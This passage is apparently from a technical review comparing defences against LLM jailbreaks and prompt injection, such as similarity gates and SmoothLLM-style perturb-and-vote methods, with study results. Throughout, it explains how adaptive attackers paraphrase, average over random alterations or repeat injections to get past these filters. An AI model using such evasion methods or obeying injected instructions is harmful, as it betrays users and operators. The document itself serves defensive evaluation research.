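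Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, measured how much paraphrasing weakens a keyword filter with eight patterns based on well-known attack phrases. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote five paraphrases of each of 60 attack prompts. The filter blocked 20% of the original jailbreaks and injections, but only 5% of their paraphrases. For attempts to extract the operator's instructions, the rate fell from 25% to 0%.

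The samples were small, and the 25% is only two blocked prompts out of eight. Maiorano also made the test harder for the filter to pass by telling the paraphrasing model to avoid the words that marked the originals as attacks. He checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases for whether they kept the attack's purpose. He did not run a similarity gate on the same prompts, so his results show how weak word matching is but not how much better embeddings would be.

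Word matching can still catch some paraphrased injections. In Munirathinam's test on business documents, his full set of detectors caught 22 of the 30 reworded injections, largely through word patterns. It caught all 18 aimed at stealing data, changing the model's role or misusing tools, but only one of the six aimed at obtaining the system's instructions.

Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) compared word matching and embeddings more directly in *TRIS*. Their defence protects a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. The attacker adds five false passages for each question. Each passage starts with the question, so that the search ranks it highly, and continues with a false answer. One layer of the defence embeds the 50 retrieved passages with a separate model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps only the largest. Another layer removes any passage whose opening shares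 too many words with the question. An attacker who knows about these layers can paraphrase the question instead of copying it.

| Attack on the Natural Questions dataset | Success with clustering only | Success with clustering and word matching |
|---|---|---|
| Question copied word for word | 33% | 3% |
| Question paraphrased | 32% | 32% |

Word matching was by far more effective than clustering against copied questions, but once the attacker paraphrased them, it removed an average of only 0.01 passages per question. Clustering worked about equally well against copied and paraphrased questions. This was also true on a second dataset, where the attack succeeded 44% of the time against clustering alone, with or without paraphrasing.

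Clustering protects less than its steady results suggest. Without a defence, the copied version of the attack succeeded 67% of the time and the paraphrased version 45%, although in slightly different set-ups. Clustering therefore stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded before paraphrasing, and less than a third afterwards. Against the paraphrased attack, it discarded about 17 of the 50 passages per question, and only about 2.5 of those 17 were false. Using a separate embedding model instead of the search system's own made no measurable difference.

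Adding a language model that checks each passage against its own knowledge reduced the paraphrased attack's success rate from 32% to 15%, but increased the time per question by 16 to 19 seconds. Munir and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows which embedding model does the clustering. The false passages contain invented facts rather than instructions, so the results may not apply to prompt injection.

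Embeddings tolerate rewording, which lets a stored-example gate recognise a reworded attack but also lets a reworded on-topic injection pass a task-relevance gate. After paraphrasing, an average of 4.97 of the five false passages still ranked among the 50 closest to the question.

### New wordings and new strategies

When a stored-example gate misses an attack, its operators can add the attack and paraphrases of it to the store. How much this helps depends on how attacks are distributed. There are about 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens, so no store can cover them all. But Damianakis and Psounis argue that working injections use a fairly small number of strategies. They conjecture that paraphrasing can turn one attack into another with the same strategy, but that small changes of wording rarely produce an attack with a different strategy.

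If this conjecture is right, adding paraphrases of a known attack fills in a region that the store already partly covers and does little against attacks that use another strategy. Gakh and Bahsi's results are consistent with this, since adding examples with swapped letters to Rebuff's store barely helped it detect attacks with repeated characters. The conjecture would also help explain why Chang and colleagues' synonym search got so few jailbreaks past the similarity lookup. Replacing words one at a time would normally keep a prompt's original strategy, whereas a language model asked for a different approach could change it.

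The evidence for the conjecture is still limited. In two public contests, only about 2% of the distinct attacks people submitted achieved their goal, as one would expect if working attacks occupy small regions. But the contests' defences may explain much of the low success rate. The conjecture also assumes that the embedding represents construction, which even the specially instructed model did only partly.

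With an ordinary embedding, attacks that use the same technique on different topics may lie far apart, so the store would need examples of each technique on each topic. Damianakis and Psounis list 34 techniques, so covering 50 topics would take 1,700 examples. Attacks usually combine several techniques, and covering every pair on every topic would take 28,050 examples. A store of that size would still be easy to search.

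But a larger store can cause more false alarms. The gate scores a message by its highest similarity to any stored example, so adding an example can raise the score but never lower it. If the threshold stays fixed, the gate will still block every message it blocked before, and it may also block some legitimate messages it used to allow.

The variety of attacks in a store therefore matters more than their number, and public collections are a poor source of variety. Damianakis and Psounis found that attackers in a contest to manipulate an email assistant favoured kinds of construction that are underrepresented in standard benchmarks. This is evidence from only one contest, but it suggests that a store built from public benchmarks may have the fewest examples of the attacks that adaptive attackers prefer.

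## Defences that alter copies of the input and take a vote

A perturb-and-vote defence relies on random changes making an attack fail in most copies of the input. Unlike a similarity gate, it needs no reference text. The idea comes from randomised smoothing, an image-recognition method that adds noise to many copies of a picture and keeps the most common label. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted this method in *SmoothLLM* to defend chatbots against jailbreaks.

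### How SmoothLLM works

SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt and changes a share q of the characters in each copy, chosen at random. It can insert a random character after each chosen one, swap each chosen character for a random one, or replace one unbroken block. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defence has no information about which part, if any, is the attack.

The model then answers every copy, and a judge (a list of phrases, a classifier or another language model) labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. If more than half the answers are jailbreaks, the vote is "jailbreak". Otherwise, including in a tie, it is "safe". SmoothLLM returns a random answer from those that agree with the vote.

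Suppose SmoothLLM makes 10 copies (N) of a 200-character prompt and changes 10% of the characters (q) in each copy, or 20 characters. If the model refuses eight of the copies and complies with two, the user gets one of the eight refusals. If it complies with eight, the user gets one of the eight harmful answers, because SmoothLLM has no step that blocks a prompt.

### The guarantee and its assumption

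Robey and colleagues prove a guarantee against attacks like GCG, which add a suffix of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request. They assume the suffix is k-unstable, meaning the attack works if fewer than k characters of the suffix change and always fails if k or more do.

Let α be the probability that the model's answer to one altered copy is safe. The copies are altered independently, so the number of safe answers follows the same rule as coin flips, and the probability that the vote comes out safe is

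Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, the formula gives these values.

| Chance that one altered copy is safe (α) | Chance that the vote of ten is safe |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0016 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.99985 |

Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy. The value for α = 0.5 is above one half only because a tie counts as safe. Adding copies strengthens the effect. With 20 copies, the chance of a safe vote rises from 0.95 to 0.98 when α is 0.7, but falls from 0.15 to 0.05 when α is 0.3.

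The value of α depends heavily on k. In an invented example, a prompt has 100 characters, half of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes ten. If three changes to the suffix are enough to make the attack fail (k = 3), α is about 0.95 and the vote is almost certain to be safe. If eight are needed (k = 8), α is about 0.05 and the chance of a safe vote is about 0.00004.

A fluent paraphrase is the extreme case of an attack that survives changes to its text. Like people, a capable language model can usually read a sentence with one letter in ten wrong. If a reworded request works on nine damaged copies out of ten and fails on the tenth, α is 0.1, and taking a vote makes the attacker's likely success nearly certain.

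### What the original tests found

GCG suffixes were very brittle. Without a defence, they jailbroke Vicuna, a small open model from 2023, 98% of the time and Llama 2 about half the time. Swapping 10% of the suffix's characters brought both rates below 1%. SmoothLLM did the same when it made more than six copies of the input and swapped characters in each.

PAIR, which has a language model write jailbreaks in ordinary prose, was much harder to stop. Robey and colleagues tested both attacks on a shared benchmark, with ten copies and q = 5%.

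| Target model | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, SmoothLLM | GCG, no defence | GCG, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 47% | 58% | 1% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 12% | 34% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 25% | 1% | 0% |

SmoothLLM roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Because the vote pushes each prompt towards almost certain success or failure, a success rate of 47% could mean that only about half the prompts usually still work after random character changes.

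A filter that rejects unnatural-looking text, without taking a vote, cut the average success of GCG's brittle suffixes to 0.5%, compared with 0.75% for SmoothLLM. The filter was weaker against PAIR, lowering its average success from 53% to about 36%, while SmoothLLM lowered it to about 21%.

Some of the paper's headline figures make the defence look better than the table does, because Robey and colleagues tried many values of N and q for those figures and reported the best result. An operator has to fix both values before the attacks arrive.

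The SmoothLLM paper also tests an adaptive attack. GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM's random character changes and vote don't provide, so the paper optimises suffixes against a version that alters tokens instead, then tests them on SmoothLLM itself. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary ones. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack still used brittle suffixes and optimised them against an approximation. The search may have failed, as in some of the Gemini tests. A more natural adaptive attack would abandon suffixes and search for prose that still works after its characters are changed.

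The judge also affected the results. For GCG, it counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase, such as an apology, as a jailbreak. When q was 20%, the model sometimes replied that the question was a jumble of unrelated words, and the judge counted that harmless reply as a jailbreak. With few copies, a higher q could therefore make the defence look worse.

Damaging every prompt also makes the model less useful. With 20 copies and q = 5%, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues suggest a variant that answers the undamaged prompt unless all the copies produce jailbreaks, and report that it is about as safe as the original defence. As they describe it, though, the variant should fail against GCG, because a brittle suffix fails on the damaged copies, the vote comes out safe, and the model answers the undamaged prompt with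 the attack intact. The low attack success rates they report are hard to reconcile with that rule.

### A certificate that tolerates exceptions

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption directly and found that it fails. As they changed more characters of a GCG suffix on Llama 2, the attack's success did not drop to zero at some point but decayed gradually. For swapped characters, the curve that fits their data is

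success after k changes ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

The last term means that about 1.3% of attacks would survive any amount of damage to the suffix.

Their replacement assumption allows for such survivors. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the attack still works with probability at most ε. Setting ε to 0 gives back the original guarantee. The probability that one copy is safe then satisfies

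α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr(at least k of the changed characters fall in the suffix),

and the same voting formula turns α into a guarantee for N copies. The probability on the right comes from counting. If a prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and the defence changes M, the chance that exactly i changes fall in the suffix is

C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

The first factor of Robey and colleagues' printed formula mistakenly has M in place of m_S, which anyone recomputing the guarantee should correct.

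Kumarappan and Mehrotra give an example in which an operator wants the defence to hold at least 95% of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. On the fitted curve, attack success drops below 5% at k = 6. For a prompt of 240 characters with a suffix of 100 and q = 10%, SmoothLLM changes 24 characters, and at least six of them land in the suffix about 98% of the time. That makes α at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. They recommend ten copies. By their formula two would be enough, because a tie counts as safe and the attack would have to succeed on both, which happens at most 0.5% of the time.

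The result depends on how the defence alters the text. When it replaces a block of characters instead of scattered ones, the fitted curve levels off at 4.3%, and attack success drops below 5% only after 28 changes. SmoothLLM would change 24 characters in the example above, so it could not offer the same guarantee.

The more serious limit is that an operator must estimate ε from known attacks, while the attacker can choose one that survives damage more often. If a fluent attack still worked on 60% of damaged copies, ε would be 0.6, α could be certified only up to 0.4, and the guarantee for ten copies would be at most 0.37. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that PAIR needs a higher k than GCG. They assume an attacker who does not adapt, test only two models with 7 billion parameters, and leave defences that reword the input to future work.

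### Rewording the copies

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) introduces SemanticSmooth, which changes the wording of each copy instead of adding typing errors. A language model rewrites each copy in one of seven ways: correcting the spelling, changing the tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing or reformatting. The target model answers each version, and the answers go to a judge and a majority vote, as in SmoothLLM.

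In SemanticSmooth, a small trained network chooses how to rewrite each prompt. It mostly picks summaries and reformatting for jailbreaks, and lighter changes such as spelling correction for ordinary requests. This preserves much more of the model's usefulness than SmoothLLM's character swaps do. On a test of following exact instructions, Vicuna scored 46.8% without a defence, 44.2% with SemanticSmooth and 18.7% with SmoothLLM.

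Ji and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests with PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves hand-written jailbreaks through many small changes. They prepared the static attacks against the undefended model and ran the adaptive ones directly against the defended model. The table gives success rates on Vicuna.

| Defence | PAIR, static | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, static | AutoDAN, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
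| None | 100% | 76% | 100% | 90% |
| SmoothLLM, swapped characters | 46% | 48% | 56% | 56% |
| Paraphrases only | 40% | 64% | 52% | 66% |
| Summaries only | 28% | 38% | 28% | 46% |
| SemanticSmooth with the trained network | 20% | 34% | 26% | 42% |

The static and adaptive columns start from different success rates without a defence, so the reductions are more useful to compare than the final rates. SemanticSmooth reduced PAIR's success by 80% in the static test but only by 55% in the adaptive one. For paraphrases alone, the reduction fell from 60% to 16%. An attack that searches for wordings that get past a paraphrasing defence is in effect searching for a request that works however it is phrased, and PAIR often found one.

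Summaries held up better. Ji and colleagues explain that a summary can remove the invented story that persuades the model to comply, but an injection often works without such a story. A summary of the cooking page might drop the line about saucepans because it has little to do with eggs, but it would probably keep a changed account number in an invoice. As with ZEDD's clean copies, an injection could also influence the model that writes the summary. These tests covered only jailbreaks, so they didn't examine either possibility.

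### Adding noise inside the model

A language model first turns each token of its input into a vector. RESTA, a defence described in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), makes ten copies of the user's part of the input and adds random noise to every token vector in each copy, leaving the text unchanged. Each of these vectors represents a single token, whereas an embedding in a similarity gate represents a whole passage.

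In the version that preserved meaning best against PAIR, the noise changes only a vector's length:

e′ = e + z × e / ‖e‖,

where e is the original vector and z is a random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Hase and colleagues chose this form because the direction of a vector may carry most of its meaning.

RESTA also differs in that it votes on individual tokens. The model proposes the next token of the answer for each of the ten copies, the most common proposal wins, and all ten continue from it. After 20 tokens, the voting stops and the model finishes the answer from the original input. Voting on only the opening works for jailbreaks because the first few words usually determine whether the model refuses. The method doesn't need a judge, but the operator needs access to the model's internals.

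The researchers compared RESTA with SmoothLLM on 82 stored PAIR prompts aimed at Vicuna. They also tried a hybrid that uses RESTA's voting method but alters characters. The last two columns give scores on tests of general usefulness, where higher is better.

| Defence | PAIR success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24.0% |
| Altered characters with RESTA's voting | 63.4% | 46.1% | 32.3% |
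| RESTA, σ = 0.4 | 50.0% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

SmoothLLM did worse in this study than in its original tests, where it roughly halved PAIR's success on Vicuna. The two studies used different judges, and this one changed 10% of the characters instead of 5%. Both found that SmoothLLM worked better against GCG than against fluent attacks. In this study, it cut GCG's success from 94% to 7% but let most of the fluent attacks through.

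RESTA's advantage over the hybrid suggests that the type of noise matters more than the voting method. The comparison with SmoothLLM is less even, because Hase and colleagues report RESTA at noise levels they picked from a range after testing, but SmoothLLM only at its default settings. All the attacks were fixed beforehand, so the 30.4% is weak evidence of what would happen against an attacker who searches for prompts that survive this noise.

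### Why the judge fails on prompt injections

Applying these jailbreak defences to prompt injection raises two difficulties. An injected instruction in plain prose is likely to survive typing errors, as fluent jailbreaks do. Even when the errors stop the instruction from working in some copies, the judge may not detect the difference.

*From Allies to Adversaries* (2024) tests an attack that plants a malicious tool among those available to an AI agent, with a description tuned so that the agent's search will retrieve it. Swapping 5% of the description's characters, as SmoothLLM does, moved its embedding away from the user's request and cut the retrieval rate from 99.21% to 41.71% on GPT. But when the search did retrieve the tool, the model called it about as often as before, so the swaps did little to weaken the description's effect on the model.

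The judge is the harder problem because a jailbreak judge looks for harmful content or the absence of a refusal, and these signs may not distinguish an obeyed injection from a normal response. Suppose an injected line makes an assistant forward an email in six copies out of ten, and the assistant does only what the user asked in the other four. A judge that looks for refusal phrases finds none and labels all ten responses as jailbreaks. A classifier that looks for harmful content labels all ten as safe, since forwarding an email is ordinary. Either way the vote is unanimous, so SmoothLLM returns one of the ten at random and the attacker succeeds with probability 0.6, the same as with a single copy.

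*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, covers 41,824 attack runs on 19 models working through long tasks. The models rarely refused an injection explicitly, and safety classifiers designed for conversations did poorly on instructions planted in an agent's environment.

RESTA does not use a judge, but it votes on only the first 20 tokens of an answer. An assistant can begin with a good summary of a web page and add the attacker's link at the end, after the voting has stopped.

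### Voting on answers instead of harm

One alternative is to combine the answers without deciding whether any of them is harmful. Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings*, give the model three versions of any outside text. One is plain, one is in Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits), and one is in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet. The model can read all three but is less likely to follow encoded instructions. For open-ended tasks, it then reads its three answers and writes a final one.

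On GPT-4o, the mixture of encodings reduced the success rate of injections in emails from 12.0% to 1.5%, and of injections in tables from 36.8% to 1.0%. Base64 alone did nearly as well, with rates of 1.9% and 1.4%, but it cut the model's score on multilingual maths problems from 53.1% to 5.2%. The mixture kept that score at 52.0%, so its main benefit over a single encoding is that it preserves the model's usefulness.

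Zhang and colleagues ran only benchmark attacks, but the method has weaknesses that an adaptive attacker could test. The three encodings are fixed and public, so the attacker can try out attacks against all of them. For tasks with a fixed set of labels, the defence adds up the model's probabilities instead of counting votes. If the plain copy gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.98 and the two encoded copies give it 0.40 each, that label totals 1.78 out of 3 and wins, even though two of the three copies favoured the correct label.

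*SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different problem with taking a simple majority of answers. Voting improves accuracy when a model's mistakes are independent and scattered, but an injection pushes every run towards the same wrong answer, which can then easily win. If an attack worked on each run with probability 0.672, the replay rate in Jain and colleagues' contests, the attacker's result would win a vote of ten about 80% of the time.

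SecInfer uses the user's task to decide which answers to count. It leaves the input unchanged and generates five answers, each under a system prompt that tells the model to reason in a different way. If the task has a fixed set of valid answers, SecInfer discards any answer outside that set before taking a vote. Suppose the task is to sort a news article into world, sports, business or science, and an injection tells the model to check for spam instead. Four of the answers are "spam" and one is "sports". A plain majority vote would return "spam", but SecInfer discards those four answers and returns "sports".

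For open-ended tasks, the defence embeds the answers, groups similar ones together and takes the most central answer from each group. A second language model then picks the one that best fits the user's instruction, or rejects them all. Checking whether an answer does what the user asked is a much better test against prompt injection than checking whether it is harmful.

Liu and colleagues report that SecInfer cut the success of seven existing attacks to nearly zero on four models, and that it also held up against six attacks designed to beat it. The injected tasks probably made the attacks easier to stop, because they included grammar correction, spam detection and printing a fixed word, whose results look nothing like an answer to the user's question.

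Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SecInfer fails when the attacker wants an answer that is wrong but still valid for the task. If the injected instruction is to file the sports article under business, "business" is a valid label and wins by four votes to one. Attackers have this goal when they want a spam filter to pass a message or a screening tool to approve a job application.

Open-ended tasks may have a similar gap. Two summaries of a web page that differ only in one added link would have almost the same embedding, so SecInfer could group them together and pass only the tampered one to the judge. The judge might still flag the link, but it would not have the clean summary for comparison.

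### Voting on an agent's actions

An agent could apply the same idea to its actions by running on several altered copies of a document and taking an action, such as making a payment or sending an email, only if most runs propose it. MELON also compares actions, from two runs, but treats agreement as a sign of an attack. Treating agreement as a sign of safety, as a vote does, is reasonable only if the alterations stop the injection in most runs.

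Random typing errors are a poor choice because they also damage the details that actions depend on. If a defence changes 10% of the characters in an invoice, an eight-digit account number survives intact in only about 43% of copies. Most runs would then propose paying a wrong account, which would differ from run to run, so no payment would reach a majority. Rewording the document would preserve the account number, but probably also the attacker's instruction.

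Hiding whole pieces of the input is more promising. In randomised ablation, another method from image recognition, each copy contains only a random part of the input. This gives a guarantee that depends on how much of the input the attacker controls. *SMSR* (2026) applies the method to agents that save notes from earlier sessions and retrieve those with the highest cosine similarity to a new request. It assumes that the attacker has planted a limited number of the notes the agent might retrieve.

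In an invented example, an agent finds 20 relevant notes, one of them planted, and answers ten times, each time from five notes chosen at random. Each run has a 15/20, or 0.75, probability of leaving out the planted note. If every run without it gives the right answer, the formula for ten copies gives a 0.98 chance of a safe vote. With three planted notes, the probability that a run contains none of them falls to 0.40, and the chance of a safe vote falls to about 0.36.

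This calculation does not depend on how the planted notes are worded, so paraphrasing them does not help the attacker once they are among the 20. The attacker has to plant more of them instead. The drawback is that the correct answer also needs support from several honest notes to win the vote. If the plumber's account number appears in only one of the 20 notes, three-quarters of the runs will not contain it, and the vote will discard the genuine number as readily as a false one.

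## The two kinds of defence compared

Similarity gates and perturb-and-vote defences rest on different assumptions, so they tend to fail against different attacks. A stored-example gate works only if a new attack resembles an old one, and a task-relevance gate works only if the injection strays from the user's subject. A perturb-and-vote defence doesn't depend on what an attack says, but it works only if small changes to the text stop the attack from working.

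### Coverage, cost and harm to honest users

The table compares a plain similarity gate with a vote of the SmoothLLM type on ten copies.

| | Similarity gate | Perturb-and-vote defence |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about attacks | They resemble stored attacks, or differ from the user's task | They fail when their text changes slightly |
| Plain prose in a known style | Usually stops it | Often lets it through |
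| String that depends on exact characters | Uncertain, because odd characters can shift the embedding | Almost always stops it |
| Plain prose in a new style or on the user's subject | Often lets it through | Often lets it through |
| Work per input | One run of a small embedding model and a search | About ten full answers and a judge |
| Harm to honest users | Blocks a few messages completely | Makes many answers somewhat worse |
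| What a white-box attacker gains | The exact score of every wording | An estimate of how often each wording will win the vote |

As the second and third rows show, Gakh and Bahsi's lookups did best on attacks written in the style of their stored examples, whereas SmoothLLM did best on GCG's brittle suffixes and much worse on fluent prose. An adaptive paraphraser would try to write a plainly worded injection that is unlike the stored attacks, and neither defence has a clear advantage against that.

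A gate is much faster. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, timed two checks that each run a small embedding model. Classifying the user's message took a median of 18.4 milliseconds, and comparing the chatbot's answer with a reference answer took 17.9. They put the time a language model needs for a full answer at 300 to 2,000 milliseconds, so each check adds between 1% and 6% to the wait. Nine extra answers, produced one after another, would add between 2.7 and 18 seconds. Running the copies in parallel avoids most of that wait but still uses about ten times the computing. Gates that rely on extra runs of a language model, such as MELON, are also slower.

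The two defences also harm honest users in different ways. A gate leaves most users unaffected and blocks a few completely. If it discards a whole document because of one suspicious line, the user loses the legitimate content as well. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, measured this loss with Prompt-Guard-2, set up to replace every flagged tool result with a short notice. On an agent running Gemma-4-12B, the filter reduced attack success from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 64.0% to 42.9%. Without an attack, the filter did not affect the agent's work. A similarity gate that discards whole documents would have the same drawback, and an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the service could trigger it deliberately.

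A voting defence harms every user, because the model works from damaged copies of the text even when nobody is attacking. Rewording the copies, as SemanticSmooth does, reduces this harm but doesn't remove it.

### Averaging over random draws

A white-box attacker can't know which characters a perturb-and-vote defence will change next time. But the attacker knows the rule for choosing them and can apply it as often as necessary on a private copy. Let r be one random alteration and p(r(x)) the probability that the model obeys the wording x after that alteration. The attacker's problem is then to

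maximise the average of p(r(x)) over all alterations r.

Nobody can try every alteration, so the attacker draws m of them at random and uses

(1/m) × [p(r₁(x)) + … + p(rₘ(x))].

A randomised defence makes new random draws each time, but an attacker only needs a wording that works on most of them. Researchers call this approach expectation over transformation, and it came into language-model research from work on fooling image-recognition systems. Randomness therefore gives no lasting secrecy, whereas a gate's stored examples can stay secret until someone leaks or infers them.

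The number of draws depends on how small a difference between wordings the attacker needs to detect. If the difference between two measured success rates must be at least twice its standard error, about ten draws per wording are enough to tell a wording that works on 60% of copies from one that works on 20%. Telling 60% from 50% takes about 200 per wording.

This makes the search slower. Scoring 1,000 wordings on a copy of a gate takes about 18 seconds at Ahmed and colleagues' speeds. Trying each wording on ten altered copies takes 10,000 model answers, or between 50 minutes and five and a half hours if the attacker runs them one at a time. An attacker who wanted 200 draws for every wording would need 200,000 answers. Working in stages requires fewer. For example, two draws for each of the 1,000 wordings, ten for the best 100 and 200 for the best ten would take 5,000 answers in total, although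 this will discard some good wordings early.

The attacker can also improve the search by scoring each wording on the share of copies it works on, instead of on the result of the vote. A wording that works on 30% of copies wins a majority vote of ten less than 5% of the time, so a search based only on the vote would usually record a failure and miss the partial success that the attacker could build on. Once the share is well above one half, the wording wins the vote more often than it works on a single copy.

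A vote makes new random draws each time, so an attacker can benefit from repeating the same injection, which isn't true of a fixed gate. If an injection on a web page has a 5% chance of getting past the vote on each visit, the chance that it works at least once in 20 visits by users of the defended assistant is about 64%.

In *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (March 2024), Liu, Yu and colleagues ran an early test of averaging against prompt-injection defences. They optimised 150-token strings on only five training examples, using a version of GCG that also takes account of the previous step's gradient. The target was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, doing seven tasks such as spam detection and summarising. Without a defence, the strings made the model give one fixed reply 81% of the time on average. Hand-written injections never worked in this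 test.

Liu and colleagues then added five defences, one at a time: paraphrasing the outside text, breaking its tokens into smaller pieces, putting quotation marks around it, warning the model about it, and repeating the user's task after it. The original strings lost 32% of their performance. When they optimised new strings with expectation over transformation, the attack recovered to 85% of the performance it had without a defence.

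The study is old and tests one model, which developers have long since replaced. None of the five defences uses voting, and only the first two alter the text. The researchers acknowledge that a filter for improbable text could catch the strings, which were unnatural. The result supports the general point that an attacker can optimise through a defence's processing, but the study did not measure how often a fluent paraphrase succeeds against a defence that uses voting.

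### A study with both a vector lookup and a vote

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, from February 2026, tests five defences in the same experiment, including a lookup of stored attack embeddings and a voting defence. It covers six small open models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 families, each with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The experiment ran 74 prompts against each combination of model and defence, for a total of 2,220 trials. A language model judged whether each answer complied with the attack, and people checked some of its judgements.

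All the attacks were static, meaning that nobody revised a prompt after seeing how a defence responded to it. The researchers collected the prompts from online forums, code repositories and earlier papers, or wrote them by hand. Many combined role-play with orders to ignore earlier instructions.

| Defence | Approximate attack success, for the models the paper singles out |
|---|---|
| A second model checks the answer | 0% on Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, 9.5% on Llama-3.2-1B |
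| Safety rules in the system prompt | Near 0% on Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, 39% on Llama-3.2-3B |
| Vector lookup | 25% to 30% on the larger models |
| Vote | 13% to 15% on Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B |
| Keyword and pattern filter | More than 30% on Gemma-3-1B, 42% on Llama-3.2-3B |

The ranges for the lookup and the vote come from different models, which could entirely explain why voting looks about twice as good. In the row for safety rules, the same defence went from near 0% to 39% when the model changed.

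The experiment also has no undefended baseline, because the researchers tested models without a defence only on a different, easier set of prompts. Llama-3.2-3B resisted all 94 injections in that set, yet 42% of the harder prompts succeeded against it with the keyword filter in place. The results therefore don't show how many attacks each defence prevented. The paper also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the lookup blocked, so a stricter threshold might have changed its ranking.

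The vote in this study uses three to five of the model's answers to the same unaltered prompt, so it isn't a perturb-and-vote defence either. Each answer is labelled safe or harmful and the majority decides, with ties going to refusal. This helps when the model complies only occasionally, but a prompt that the model obeys nearly every time will pass nearly every vote, however sensitive it is to character changes. GCG's suffixes, which SmoothLLM reliably stops, would probably get past this vote.

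None of the studies covered here tests a similarity gate and a perturb-and-vote defence against the same white-box paraphrasing attacker. Comparing results from separate studies cannot replace such a test. For example, the 1.4% success rate against GuardrailAgent and adaptive PAIR's 34% against SemanticSmooth come from experiments that differ in the attacker's aims, target models, harmful requests and judges.

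### What a fair test needs

A fair test would give the attacker the same budget against each defence and run a separate search against each one. *APEX* is a useful model because it optimises each attack separately against every defence, using feedback from that defence, and reports the original and adaptive attacks on the same cases. In its attacks on ordinary tools, only the attacker's instruction changes, while the task, tools, defence settings and scoring stay fixed. The search also favours injections that still allow the user's task to be completed, since the user is less likely to notice them.

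The comparison depends on whether the tester counts the attacker's budget in attempts or in model answers. A budget of 1,000 attempts gives the attacker 1,000 model answers against a gate and 10,000 against a vote of ten. A budget of 1,000 model answers allows only 100 attempts against the vote. Counting attempts suits an attacker who has to use the live system, while counting model answers, as a measure of computing time, suits one with a private copy. A thorough test would report attack success at several budgets in both units.

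A good comparison would also report evasion and end-to-end success separately. SmoothLLM has no evasion rate in the usual sense because it never blocks a prompt. The closest equivalent is the share of altered copies on which the attack works. Reporting that share next to the final result would show whether a defence succeeded because the alterations broke the attack or only because the vote happened to come out in its favour.

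Any defence can stop more attacks by interfering with more honest use, so the test has to compare defences at the same level of interference. Matching false positive rates on ordinary prompts isn't enough, as Shire and Kim found with PIDS-Bench. Their strongest detector, a trained classifier, had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.988 on a standard test. It flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but about 31% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections that touched on subjects such as security or system prompts.

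Adjusting the threshold did not solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three detectors, each trained five times. No threshold kept the F1 score at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of those 872 prompts. The lowest average rate that met the F1 requirement was about 23%. In one training run, the strongest detector gave 63% of a larger set of such prompts an attack probability of 0.1 or less and 32% a probability of 0.9 or more. Only about 5% scored in between, so moving the threshold within that range changes few classifications.

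The researchers also trained the defence on harmless examples that looked like attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts they had written themselves, but most false alarms on prompts from public collections remained. A defence can therefore appear to have stopped overblocking because its developers wrote both the training examples and the test.

PIDS-Bench doesn't include a similarity gate or a vote. A stored-example gate would probably have similar trouble with security-related messages, because a lesson about prompt injection often quotes the attacks in the gate's store. A fair test would therefore match false positive rates separately for ordinary and security-related messages. Since a vote worsens answers instead of blocking messages, the test also needs a measure that applies to both defences, such as the share of honest tasks completed correctly with and without an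 attack.

Finally, the tester has to show that the search works. Dhouib and colleagues developed RAISED, a defence that trains a model to behave the same way whether or not a tool's output contains an injection. On the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, it reduced attack success on Gemma-4-12B from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried PISmith, an automated attacker that learns from the target's replies. For most combinations of model and defence, its reward stayed at exactly zero and so didn't distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

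Dhouib and colleagues limited their claims to fixed attacks. They did not present those runs as evidence that adaptive attacks fail against RAISED, writing in October 2026 that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

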